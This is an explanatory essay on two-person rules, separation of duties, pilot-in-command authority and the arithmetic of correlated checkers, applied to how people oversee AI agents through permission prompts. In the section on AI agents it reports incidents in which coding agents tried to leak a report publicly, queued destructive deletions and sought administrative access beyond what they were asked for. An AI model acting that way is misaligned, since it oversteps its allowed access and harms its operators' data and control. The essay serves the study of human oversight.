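# Two-person rules, separation of duties and pilot-in-command authority as models for keeping decisions in human hands

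## What it means to reserve a decision to accountable people

A reserved decision is an action that may go ahead only if one or more named, accountable people, called approvers, authorize it. Nuclear forces, banks and airlines reserve decisions in different ways. Nuclear forces follow a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to take part in an action so that neither can do it alone. Banks practise separation of duties, dividing a process among people so that no one person can both carry out and conceal a wrongful transaction. Airlines rely on the pilot in command, the one pilot who is directly responsible for a flight and has final authority over the aircraft's operation. All three arrangements are older than AI, but they have drawn new interest because AI systems can now change files, run commands and send payments, and the people who run those systems have to decide which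 actions a machine may not take alone.

### A missile, a wire transfer and an emergency landing

In *Two-man rule*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2018) describes the standard nuclear example, in which the crew of an American silo had to turn two keys at the same time to launch a Titan II missile. The switches were too far apart for one person to work both. The rule also covers maintenance, and the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* bars any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

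In a bank, one employee enters a large wire transfer and a second checks and releases it. This is dual control, the banking form of the two-person rule, also called the four-eyes principle or maker-checker. The second person is needed because Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, settles each transfer immediately and irrevocably, and a single transfer can be as large as one cent under $1 billion. These details about Fedwire come from *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for examiners at the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. The guide directs examiners to consider whether different people originate payment orders, approve them and set up access rights. Access rights matter because an employee who could create user accounts could use them to both enter and release a transfer.

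Separation of duties is broader than dual control. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a 2020 textbook chapter on the security of payment systems, illustrates it with a company purchase. A manager decides on the purchase, a purchasing clerk raises the order, a store clerk records the arrival of the goods, an accounts clerk compares the invoice with the order and the store's receipt, and the accounts manager signs the cheque. None of them repeats another's work, but a manager who wanted to pay an invented supplier would still need the store clerk to record goods that never came. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004) describes one person's work as serving "as proof for the accuracy of another".

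Writers use these terms loosely. Some use "segregation of duties" for any rule that requires two people, and *Banking and Bookkeeping* treats dual control as one of two ways to separate duties. The choice between the two depends largely on how soon a fraud would be discovered. A bank that guarantees another bank's loan may learn of a fraud only when the borrower defaults, so it makes sense to have two managers authorize the guarantee. Cashiers can easily take cash, but the bank counts the drawer every evening, so it can catch a theft quickly without requiring a second signature.

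In the third example, pilot-in-command authority, one person can decide alone. If smoke fills an airliner's cabin, the captain may turn for the nearest runway without asking anyone's consent. The American rule, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the captain to depart from other flight rules as far as the emergency demands, and requires a written report afterwards if the regulator asks for one.

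### Veto and final authority

Two-person rules and separation of duties give each participant a veto. If one person withholds a key or a release, the action does not go ahead. This works well when the wrongful act is the worst outcome and waiting does little harm. Final authority works better when inaction is itself dangerous. If two pilots each had a veto and disagreed about where to land a damaged aircraft, they would keep flying it. Giving one of them the final say guards against delay and makes clear who is in charge and who is responsible, but it also means that one person's bad decision stands.

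Aviation uses both shared and individual authority, sharing it before a flight, when there is time to consult. Kipp Lau, a pilot and safety consultant, writes in the aviation news outlet AIN that an American airline captain shares responsibility with a dispatcher for planning and releasing a flight. The captain's full authority begins once the aircraft moves under its own power for the purpose of flight.

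Nuclear forces combine the two designs in another way. Their weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes the two-person rule as a common way to manage it. In the United States, however, the order comes from the president alone, so the two-person rule in the silo protects against a rogue officer but offers no formal protection against a rash president.

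Wellerstein's *NC3 Decision Making* (2019) collects the arguments for giving one person the decision to use nuclear weapons: a crisis may leave only minutes to decide, an enemy might doubt a threat that depends on several people agreeing, and weighty decisions need a single mind, much as Plato held that a ship needs a single captain. Wellerstein is unpersuaded by the last, noting that Plato went on to recommend dictatorship. A fourth argument, that civilians should control the weapons, does not require that only one civilian decide, since a rule could demand the assent of two. On deterrence, Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard states that decide collectively as less credible. The argument from speed holds up best, but it applies only when time is short.

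A veto also has its own weakness, because the second person may add nothing. The rule works best when that person checks the decision independently, using their own information and not relying on the first person's conclusion. Two checkers who share information, training or pressures tend to miss the same problem. Because of this correlated error, two signatures can provide little more protection than one.

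### Judgment, execution and answerability

A rule can reserve three things to people. Judgment is deciding whether an action is right. Execution is the physical step that makes it happen, such as turning a key or pressing a release button. Answerability is having to account for the action afterwards and bear the consequences.

Missile officers mainly share the execution of a launch order. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical and military, and the two-person rule divides the ability between two people. Crews still have some room for judgment. At least one American submarine captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime, but Lewis and Tertrais expect crews to obey in the vast majority of cases.

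A captain makes the final decisions and is accountable for them, but may leave the controls to a copilot or an autopilot. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, refers to the captain's "final authority and final responsibility". A person can also be accountable while having little part in the judgment or the work. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, American chief executives certify that financial reports prepared by other people are truthful.

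People can also be held accountable when no disaster has occurred. *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases* (Choi, 2025) quotes the drafters of a 1910 air treaty, who wanted states to punish breaches of the flying rules whether or not an accident followed. They feared that pilots who broke the rules and got away with it by luck would learn the wrong lesson.

Problems arise when a rule secures one of the three elements, judgment, execution or answerability, and people assume it has secured the others. An approver who releases a payment without understanding it has carried out the decision and become answerable for it, but the judgment was made by whoever prepared the request. Accountable people can also lose control of execution. *Banking and Bookkeeping* warns that in some accounting software the separation of duties is only "a skin in the user interface", which technical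 staff with access to the underlying database can bypass. Physical separation, such as the distance between two missile switches, is harder to bypass than a software setting.

### Where the designs came from

Banks and carriers of gold used the two-person rule before the Cold War. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces it to at least 1855, when an English railway company shipped gold in safes with two different locks and kept the keys off the train, though thieves copied both keys. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever a vault was opened or closed, chiefly to protect companies from liability. The earliest nuclear document that Pedersen found is a June 1962 memorandum from President Kennedy. Its attachment, on locking devices for the weapons, listed protection against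 "an individual psychotic" as the first aim. It is unclear how the practice spread from banks to nuclear weapons, but Pedersen theorizes that other industries copied the banks.

Separation of duties grew out of bookkeeping. When medieval trading firms became too large for one family to supervise, they hired outside managers and needed a way to keep them honest. In double-entry bookkeeping, which historians have found in the records of Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo, each transaction is entered in two books. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the two books, so most frauds required at least two people.

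Aviation adopted the captain's authority from seafaring. According to AIN, early flying had little need for a formal commander until flying boats such as the Pan Am Clippers began operating with crews of several people. The American rule on the captain's authority has changed little since the 1930s.

### AI agents and the permission prompt

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending payments. Many agents work under a simple form of reserved decision called a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to allow or refuse one specific action. For example, a programmer who has asked an agent to tidy up a project might see a prompt to let it delete a folder.

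Some of what AI agents attempt would alarm a bank supervisor. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three incidents inside the company. When one agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to take a role with full administrative control. An automated checker stopped all three. Like a wire transfer, a data leak or a deletion cannot be reliably undone.

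In principle, a permission prompt is a form of dual control in which the agent enters the transaction, as a clerk would, and a person releases it. But unlike a clerk who enters a false payment, an agent can't be fired or prosecuted, so only humans can be held accountable. The approver often knows only what the agent has displayed, which makes an independent check difficult. Approvers also face far more decisions than under traditional dual control. Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

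Two human weaknesses can undermine a person's control over a decision reserved to them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Approval fatigue is the tendency to scrutinize requests for approval less carefully as their number grows. It hardly arises under a two-person rule for missiles, because launch orders are rare.

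If an agent is already doing damage, the cockpit model, in which one person has clear authority to halt it, would work better than a rule that two managers must agree before anyone stops it. The right design therefore depends on the action. A company might want a veto before an agent sends money, and one person's final authority once something has gone wrong.

### What each kind of evidence can show

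The text of a rule shows what its writers intended and whom they meant to hold responsible, but not what people do when they are busy. According to *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a typical company keeps a checklist of about 300 internal controls, many of which are formal compliance with little effect on real risk. Theory can establish how much a second check would help under stated assumptions, above all about how independently the two checkers err, but it takes observation to find out whether those assumptions hold in a given office.

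Case reports show, step by step, how a safeguard failed, and one good case is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard cannot fail. But case reports are little help in estimating how often safeguards fail. Investigators write up the frauds that succeeded and the aircraft that crashed, and no one can count the frauds that a second key discouraged because, as Pedersen observes, those frauds never happened.

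Experiments provide the missing comparison because researchers can plant a known number of errors and see who catches them. But the stakes in experiments are small. In one trial of permission prompts that Anthropic reports, paid testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and dangerous commands never ran even when testers approved them. People may be more careful with their employer's data, or less careful after months of the same prompts.

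Usage records cover a large amount of real work, but they don't show how carefully people considered each decision. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They may have stopped reading the prompts, or they may be paying attention and finding that most requests are harmless. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are probably routine, but it also sells Claude Code, which is a reason to look closely at how it graded the results.

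AI policy documents are rule texts with a shorter history. They record what a company or government has committed to do, and they can go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced prompts with an automated checker as the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

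## What the nuclear, banking and aviation rules require

The nuclear rules are by far the most detailed of the three. They cover who may stand beside a weapon, when a colleague may go out of sight and when an officer on duty may sleep. Bank supervisors mostly state principles and let each bank write its own procedures. The American rule on a captain's authority has three short clauses.

### The Air Force's two-person concept

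The US Air Force calls its two-person rule the Two-Person Concept. The current version is in its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), "surety" being the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. This instruction replaced several older ones, including *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). The stated aim in 2013 was to "make sure that a lone individual cannot perform" a wrong or unauthorized act on a weapon, whereas the current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more realistic, since a second person makes tampering harder to do and easier to notice but can't make it impossible.

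A team needs at least two people authorized by the commander. Each must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which the Air Force uses to monitor whether people are fit to work with nuclear weapons. Each must also have completed surety training, be assigned to the task, know its surety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Even a cook with a spotless record couldn't pair with a technician who is repairing a missile's guidance set, because the cook wouldn't recognize a wrong step. Team members must also step in at once to stop a wrong act, and report it to a supervisor.

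Some pairs don't count even if both people have good records. Two people with only interim reliability certification can't form a team, and neither can a guard who controls the entrance to an area and someone working inside it. The Air Force also excludes anyone with access to Sigma 14 information, a category of Energy Department secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without authorization. This is presumably because such a person could defeat the safeguards in ways an ordinary partner would not notice.

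The two-person rule applies in "no-lone zones" around weapons, weapon systems and certain critical components, such as devices that hold launch codes. A violation occurs when a lone person in a zone could have tampered with something, even if they did not. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague had no opportunity to tamper with anything. The instruction gives the example of someone using a lavatory inside the zone while a full team stays outside and knows where that person is.

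A team may depart from the rule when an emergency poses an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of a weapon. War-plan exercises don't count as emergencies. The Air Force also allows a few planned exceptions. For instance, during some maintenance at a launch center, one qualified person may watch a door alone if the crew has removed all critical components, the entrance has two combination locks and nobody knows both combinations.

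The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023, amended December 2024) apply "even during war". In an emergency, a commander may deviate from a specific safety rule but must report the deviation as soon as practical. Even then, the commander may not fire a nuclear weapon, or hand one to another country's forces, without a valid order.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

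The same safety rules govern the Minuteman III, the land-based missile that the United States keeps ready to launch. Two officers staff each underground launch control center, which is connected to its squadron's missiles. One officer at a time may sleep, but both must be awake if the container holding the authentication codes is unlocked, the blast door is not secure, or anyone else is in the room, with an exception for certain senior commanders.

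The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a launch would have gone at Delta One, a Cold War launch center that is now a historic site. After an alarm and a coded message over the speakers, the two officers would have checked that the message was authentic, unlocked a small red safe and taken out two launch keys. Each would have put a key into a separate console and strapped into a chair. The commander would then have called out the codes character by character while the deputy verified and repeated them. Then both would have turned their keys at the same time, at switches 12 feet apart.

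The present procedure has the same structure. Both officers must authenticate the order before the crew sends any command to a missile. The safe has two locks, and both officers must open it, according to *MAF life*, a 2015 U.S. Air Force photograph caption. The crew then "enables" the missile, which unlocks it electronically. A code controller quoted in Wiese's Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, compares this step to cocking a pistol. To fire, the crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, which is too many for one person to turn alone.

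Accounts differ on how much protection the enabling code once gave. Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of the system, maintained that before 1977 the code was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used. If Blair was right, the electronic lock did nothing in those years to stop a crew that wanted to launch, and the protection came from the other steps.

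A successful key turn sends what the Air Force calls a launch vote, which can go to any number of missiles in the squadron but doesn't launch them at once. Two different votes produce a launch, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The second vote comes from another launch center or an airborne command post, so a conspiracy would have to include people in two places who can't see each other.

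Other launch centers can also stop a launch. Normally at least two centers must monitor every missile in a squadron and be able to send it an "inhibit" command, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must start inhibiting immediately. To give crews time to do this, a timer that starts with a single vote must run for at least 30 minutes. This implies that a single vote could take effect if nobody cancelled it before the timer ran out. The code controller whom Wiese quotes makes a stronger claim, that "One crew can't launch by themselves". The two accounts agree as long as other crews are alive and watching. If only one center can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, the U.S. Air Force normally requires its crew to clear the launch codes from the equipment and keep only the code that inhibits a launch.

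This veto does not extend to a launch that the president has ordered. One dissenting officer can withhold a crew's vote, but the system's designers made sure that the missiles could launch without it. If one center tries to inhibit an authorized launch, several others can override it. The reliability program screens out both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to turn their keys when ordered.

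### The president's sole authority and Major Hering's question

All these checks establish whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. A primer by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes how the president gives the order. He can choose from war plans in a satchel that an aide carries, and he identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The order then goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. The president does not need anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

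Senior officers take part in this process but have no veto. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015), the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders in the field. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that this made the chairman part of the chain of communication, not the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

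The president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons rests largely on policy tradition. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the use of atomic weapons to the president, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* recounts that President Truman kept the decision for himself partly to limit what his generals could do. He worried that the military would act without civilian consent, and requiring one civilian's approval reduced that danger.

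Most current reform proposals concern a first strike. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Reformers in Congress generally accept that this leaves no time to consult anyone. A first strike need not be so hurried, and several bills would restrict a president's power to order one. Few members have signed on to them, and Dumbacher thinks they are unlikely to advance.

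In 1973, while President Nixon was embroiled in the Watergate scandal, Major Harold Hering was training as an Air Force missile officer, a job that would require him to carry out launch orders. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* reports that he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that some check would prevent one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

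The Air Force removed Hering from the course. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts that he told a board of inquiry his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to be able to tell whether an order was lawful. The Air Force held that this was beyond his "need to know". The board recommended his discharge, and he left the service after two years of appeals.

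The Air Force had a serious reason to worry about Hering's question, because a deterrent loses credibility if each crew may debate a launch order first. But Hering had also found a gap in the rules. Missile crews are too far removed to judge the president's state of mind, and the rules give no veto to anyone closer to the president.

### One payment from entry to reconciliation

Bank supervisors want no comparable exception for senior executives. A chief executive may decide to spend $40 million, but the payment must still go through dual control.

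Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to wire $40 million to a supplier. A clerk in the bank's wire room confirms that the request came from the customer, often by calling a telephone number the bank already has on file, because a fraudster could have supplied any number in the request itself. The clerk then enters the amount, the receiving bank and the supplier's account number. The software records the clerk's user name and marks the payment as pending, so no money moves yet.

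A second employee checks the clerk's entry against the customer's request. Some banks have the verifier type the amount and account number again without seeing the clerk's figures, and the software compares the two versions. This catches typing errors well, but it doesn't catch a forged request, because both employees copy the same false account number from the same document. If the verifier finds a mistake, the payment should go back to the clerk, because a verifier who corrected the account number and then released the payment would be the only person to have checked the new version.

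The verifier now releases the payment or, if it exceeds a set limit, passes it to a more senior officer for release. The software should not let the user who entered the payment release it. Once the payment is released, Fedwire moves the money between the two banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve, and the transfer is final.

At the end of the day or the next morning, an employee who neither entered nor released the transfers reconciles the bank's records with the Federal Reserve's statement and investigates anything that appears in only one of them. This limits how long a theft can stay hidden, which makes it harder for an employee to steal repeatedly. It won't bring back a stolen $40 million, but it gives the bank a better chance of tracing the money before the recipient moves it on.

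### Supervisors' guidance and the NIST controls

American bank examiners look for this pattern throughout a bank. Under the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, for example, a loan officer should not pay out loans he or she has approved. The manual distinguishes dual control from joint custody, in which two people share responsibility for physical items such as the contents of a vault. Missile keys are closer to joint custody, because both officers handle them but neither reviews a decision the other has made.

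The international standard is more general. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors, published its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* in 1998. One of its principles is that banks should separate duties appropriately and avoid giving anyone conflicting responsibilities. Where conflicts remain possible, banks should identify them and have someone independent monitor them. The committee set no amount above which a payment needs a second signature. This flexibility helps small banks, which may have too few employees to split every task, but two banks can both follow the principle and offer quite different protection.

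Computer-security standards turn these ideas into settings an administrator can configure. The main American catalogue is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last fully revised in 2020. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies do so voluntarily. Its control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organization to identify and document which duties need different people, and then to define access rights to match. In NIST's example, security staff who manage access rights should not also manage the audit records, since they could then grant themselves access and erase the evidence.

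A related control, AC-3(2), covers dual authorization, which NIST also calls two-person control. The system must not carry out certain commands until two authorized people have approved them. Each organization decides which commands these are. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risks of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

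NIST includes separation of duties in its standard sets of controls for systems of moderate and high importance, but it leaves dual authorization out of all its standard sets and offers it as an optional addition. An agency can therefore meet the full standard for its most sensitive systems without requiring two people to approve any command.

### The Clark-Wilson model

Access rights that bar a clerk from releasing payments offer little protection if the clerk can edit the payment file directly. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security at the time concentrated on keeping secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that nobody, including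 authorized users, should be able to corrupt the records through fraud or error.

The Clark-Wilson model combines separation of duties with the "well-formed transaction". Users can change important data only by running certified programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, a program that takes $100 from one account must add $100 to another, so the books still balance. Separate checking procedures confirm that the data are valid to begin with, for example by comparing stock records with what is in the warehouse.

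The computer controls access through a list of triples, each of which names a user, a program and the data on which that user may run it. For the $40 million payment, the list might contain

- (clerk, *enter payment*, payment file)
- (verifier, *release payment*, payment file)

but no entry that lets the clerk run the release program. The system must authenticate each user before running anything, and every program must write enough to a log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. Programs may add to the log but never overwrite it. When a program takes in data from outside, such as a customer's request, it must either turn the data into a valid record or reject them.

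Clark and Wilson separated rules that a computer can enforce from rules that a person must certify. A computer can check whether a user, a program and the data it would change are on the list of permitted combinations, but it can't tell whether the list separates the right duties, so a person has to certify that. Under the model, nobody who certifies a program may run it. Otherwise a programmer could approve a payment program with a hidden flaw and then exploit the flaw.

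The simplest way to separate duties in such a list is to give each employee permission either to enter payments or to release them, but not both. This is inflexible, since a bank with six wire-room employees might want any of them to do either job on a given day. Under a dynamic version of the rule, an employee may hold both permissions but may not use both on the same payment. This makes better use of a small staff, but it depends on the system keeping a reliable history of each payment, and it lets any two employees commit fraud by working together.

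### Mandatory leave and job rotation

Neither version of the rule stops two employees who conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who takes part in a transaction, so that conspirators can't count on being paired. If a dishonest clerk has one accomplice among ten possible verifiers, and the software picks the verifier at random, a false payment has a one in ten chance of reaching the accomplice. The chance that five false payments all reach the accomplice is one in 100,000. The other verifiers might still miss the fraud.

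Banks more often rely on mandatory leave. The FDIC recommends that officers and employees spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties each year, through vacation, a temporary change of duties or both, because many embezzlements need daily upkeep. A clerk who steals one customer's deposit may cover the gap with the next customer's, and must then cover that gap too. The clerk also has to alter statements and deflect questions every day. While the clerk is away, complaints go to someone who has no reason to hide the theft.

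This works only if somebody else does the absent employee's job. If the work piles up until the employee returns, the absence reveals very little. In a 1996 supervisory letter on absences from sensitive positions, the Federal Reserve added that banks should cut off remote access to their systems during the absence, because the employee could otherwise keep a fraud going while away.

Job rotation breaks up working pairs for longer and has new people look at old records. But rotated employees are weaker checkers until they learn what normal transactions look like. Nuclear forces have less of this problem because their procedures change slowly and every crew trains on the same ones. Rotated bank employees also learn how several parts of the process work, and if the bank forgets to withdraw their old access rights, they may be able to both enter and release a payment.

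### The captain's authority, clause by clause

Aviation rules focus less on preventing a captain from acting alone than on settling in advance who will decide. Section 91.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes the pilot in command both "directly responsible for" and "the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, so the power and the blame can't fall to different people. The definition in section 1.1 requires this pilot to hold the right qualifications for the aircraft and somebody to designate them before or during the flight, so two pilots shouldn't have to work out who is in charge after an engine fails.

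In an emergency, the second clause lets the captain deviate "from any rule of this part", meaning the general operating rules in part 91. The emergency must arise in flight and require immediate action, and the captain may deviate only as far as the emergency requires. The clause is therefore narrower than Lau's summary of its effect in AIN, "all bets are off". A captain with smoke in the cabin may ignore an assigned altitude to descend, but couldn't use the smoke to excuse an unrelated breach an hour earlier.

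The third clause lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ask for a written report, but nobody has to approve the deviation beforehand. The Air Force's rule for missile commanders also allows a deviation in an emergency and calls for a report later, but it keeps an absolute ban on launching without an order. Section 91.3 has no equivalent ban, evidently because no single operating rule was considered more important than getting the aircraft down safely.

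American airlines operate under a further emergency rule, section 121.557, which lets the captain take any action he or she considers necessary in an emergency that requires an immediate decision. The reporting duty is stricter, since a captain who deviates from the rules must report it within ten days of returning to home base, whether or not the FAA asks. According to AIN, airline emergencies also draw closer scrutiny than others, and air traffic managers must notify FAA headquarters of incidents involving airlines.

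*Rules of the Air*, Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, is the international counterpart, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. It makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not" and gives the pilot final authority over the "disposition" of the aircraft while in command. The pilot may depart from the rules only where this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". That sounds stricter than the American wording, though in a real emergency the two tests would usually lead to the same result.

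ICAO's Annex 6, which covers airline operations, makes the captain responsible for the safety of everyone on board once the doors are closed, and for the aircraft itself from when it is ready to move for takeoff until it comes to rest and the engines are off. A captain who breaks local regulations because of an emergency must notify the local authority without delay. National governments put these standards into their own law and may notify ICAO where their rules differ, but Annex 2 applies without exceptions over the high seas.

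Both systems assume each flight has a pilot in command, but the FAA proposed in 2025 to drop the role for some drones that fly beyond their operators' sight.

### What the dispatcher must agree to

The captain of a U.S. airline flight cannot authorize its departure alone. The dispatcher, a licensed specialist on the ground, plans the route and fuel and follows the weather. The joint responsibility of captain and dispatcher that AIN describes comes from section 121.533, which also makes the airline responsible for how it runs its flights. Under section 121.663, both must sign the release, and each may sign "only if they both believe" that the flight can be made safely.

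An airline dispatcher and captain each sign for a flight because they have concluded that it is safe. This applies the two-person rule to a judgment about safety, whereas missile officers turn their keys because they agree that an order is authentic. The dispatcher can see weather and traffic across the whole route, while the captain knows the condition of the crew and the aircraft. If either refuses to sign, the flight stays at the gate.

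After takeoff, the dispatcher must still monitor the flight, pass on safety information, and cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't continue safely as planned. Under section 121.627, the captain may not continue toward an airport if either of them believes the flight can't get there safely, unless the captain thinks there is no safer course. In that case, the rule treats continuing as an emergency. The dispatcher's objection therefore has legal force, but the captain can override it and will have to account for doing so.

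Under section 121.557, a dispatcher who learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision must warn the captain, find out the captain's decision and have it recorded. If communication fails, authority to act passes to the dispatcher, who also knows the flight and must declare an emergency and take whatever action he or she considers necessary.

### Flight-control software that refuses commands

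A captain has legal authority over the aircraft but not always full physical control of it. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has used these computers to keep its airliners inside a "flight envelope", the range of speeds, angles and forces the aircraft can safely withstand. In normal operation, an A320 won't bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard the pilot pushes the sidestick. If the pilot pulls all the way back, the aircraft climbs as steeply as it can without stalling.

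Boeing took a different approach with the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. As the pilot approaches a limit, the controls push back with increasing force, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the limit. The design literally preserves the captain's final authority while ensuring that nobody crosses a limit without noticing.

The case for hard limits is that pilots in an emergency have little time to be precise. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull back fully on an Airbus and get close to the best possible climb, with no risk of stalling through overreaction. But the limits include a safety margin that the pilot cannot use. Regulators require an airliner's structure to survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, so a pilot who is about to hit the ground might sensibly choose to bend the aircraft. Engineers ruled that out years earlier, without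 knowing the circumstances. Still, stalls and loss of control are much more common than situations in which a pilot needs to overstress the wings.

Hard limits also depend on sensors. When several sensors fail or disagree, an Airbus normally drops some of its protections and gives the pilots more direct control. Sensors that are wrong but agree with one another are harder to deal with. In 2014, ice jammed two sensors on an Airbus A321 in the same position, and the computers lowered the nose against the pilots' commands. European regulators then ordered airlines to add an emergency procedure in which pilots disable the protection by switching off two of the three units that supply air data, so a captain's final authority in that situation depends on knowing the procedure.

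## When a second approval reduces error and when it does not

Missile crews, wire-transfer rooms and airline dispatch offices rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses. How much the second person helps depends mainly on whether the two tend to miss the same things.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss a bad action with probability m. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability m × m. If each misses one bad action in ten, for example, one in 100 gets past both.

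Correlated error shrinks this gain. Let r stand for the correlation between their misses, from 0 when the misses are unrelated to 1 when the two always miss the same actions. Then

probability that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. Of every 100 bad actions, more than five get past both people, so adding the second checker cuts the number missed by less than half.

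Suppose that 53 of 1,000 bad actions are disguised so well that neither checker could detect them, as when a forged payment request gets past both the clerk and the verifier. Each checker also misses about 47 of the other 947, but their misses are independent, so only about two of these get past both. Together, the pair misses about 55 bad actions. A third checker of the same kind would reduce the total only to about 53, and adding a tenth would not reduce it further.

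However accurate the checkers are, adding a second one can reduce the error rate by a factor of at most 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of reliability in aviation, gives the standard engineering calculation. If two parts each have a 0.0001 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is one in 100 million, ten thousand times smaller than the chance of one part failing. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is only about a hundred times smaller.

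Downer's examples show how easily independence fails. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. An identical backup took over, hit the same problem and shut down milliseconds later. Engineers try to avoid this by giving backups different designs or different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS. Experiments suggest that varied designs are safer than identical copies, though less safe than they would be if they failed independently.

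Engineers at nuclear plants have long used another form of the joint-miss formula for human error. Their standard method, THERP, dates from 1983 and sets r at 0.05 for low dependence between two actions, about 0.14 for moderate and 0.5 for high. Two checkers who each miss 10% would then jointly miss 1.45%, 2.3% or 5.5%. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the method's creators documented no basis for these values and themselves recommended revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for four decades.

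Yang and Park's own estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, range from about 0.2 to 1. But each estimate concerns two actions by the same person, and one person's mistakes are probably more correlated than two people's would be. The data are also sparse, since no pair of actions failed together more than twice. An r of 0.5 is plausible for two approvers, but it is an illustration and not a measured value.

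### What a second veto costs

Approvers also refuse good actions. If each independently refuses 5% of them, requiring both approvals blocks about 9.8% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, studied this trade-off with a model in which fallible people judge projects that are either good or bad, and tell each other only their verdicts. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* they compared "hierarchies", where a project needs successive approvals, with "polyarchies", where any one approver can accept it. Hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones. For two approvers with the error rates above, judging independently, the results are:

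| Rule | Bad actions approved | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 10% | 5% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either may approve | 19% | 0.25% |

If r is 0.5 for both kinds of error, a pair who must both approve lets through 5.5% of bad actions and refuses 7.4% of good ones. Two people who think alike let through more bad actions than two who judge independently, but they also refuse fewer good ones. They still take up just as much working time, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), also by Sah and Stiglitz, counts those hours and the delay among the disadvantages of adding people to a decision.

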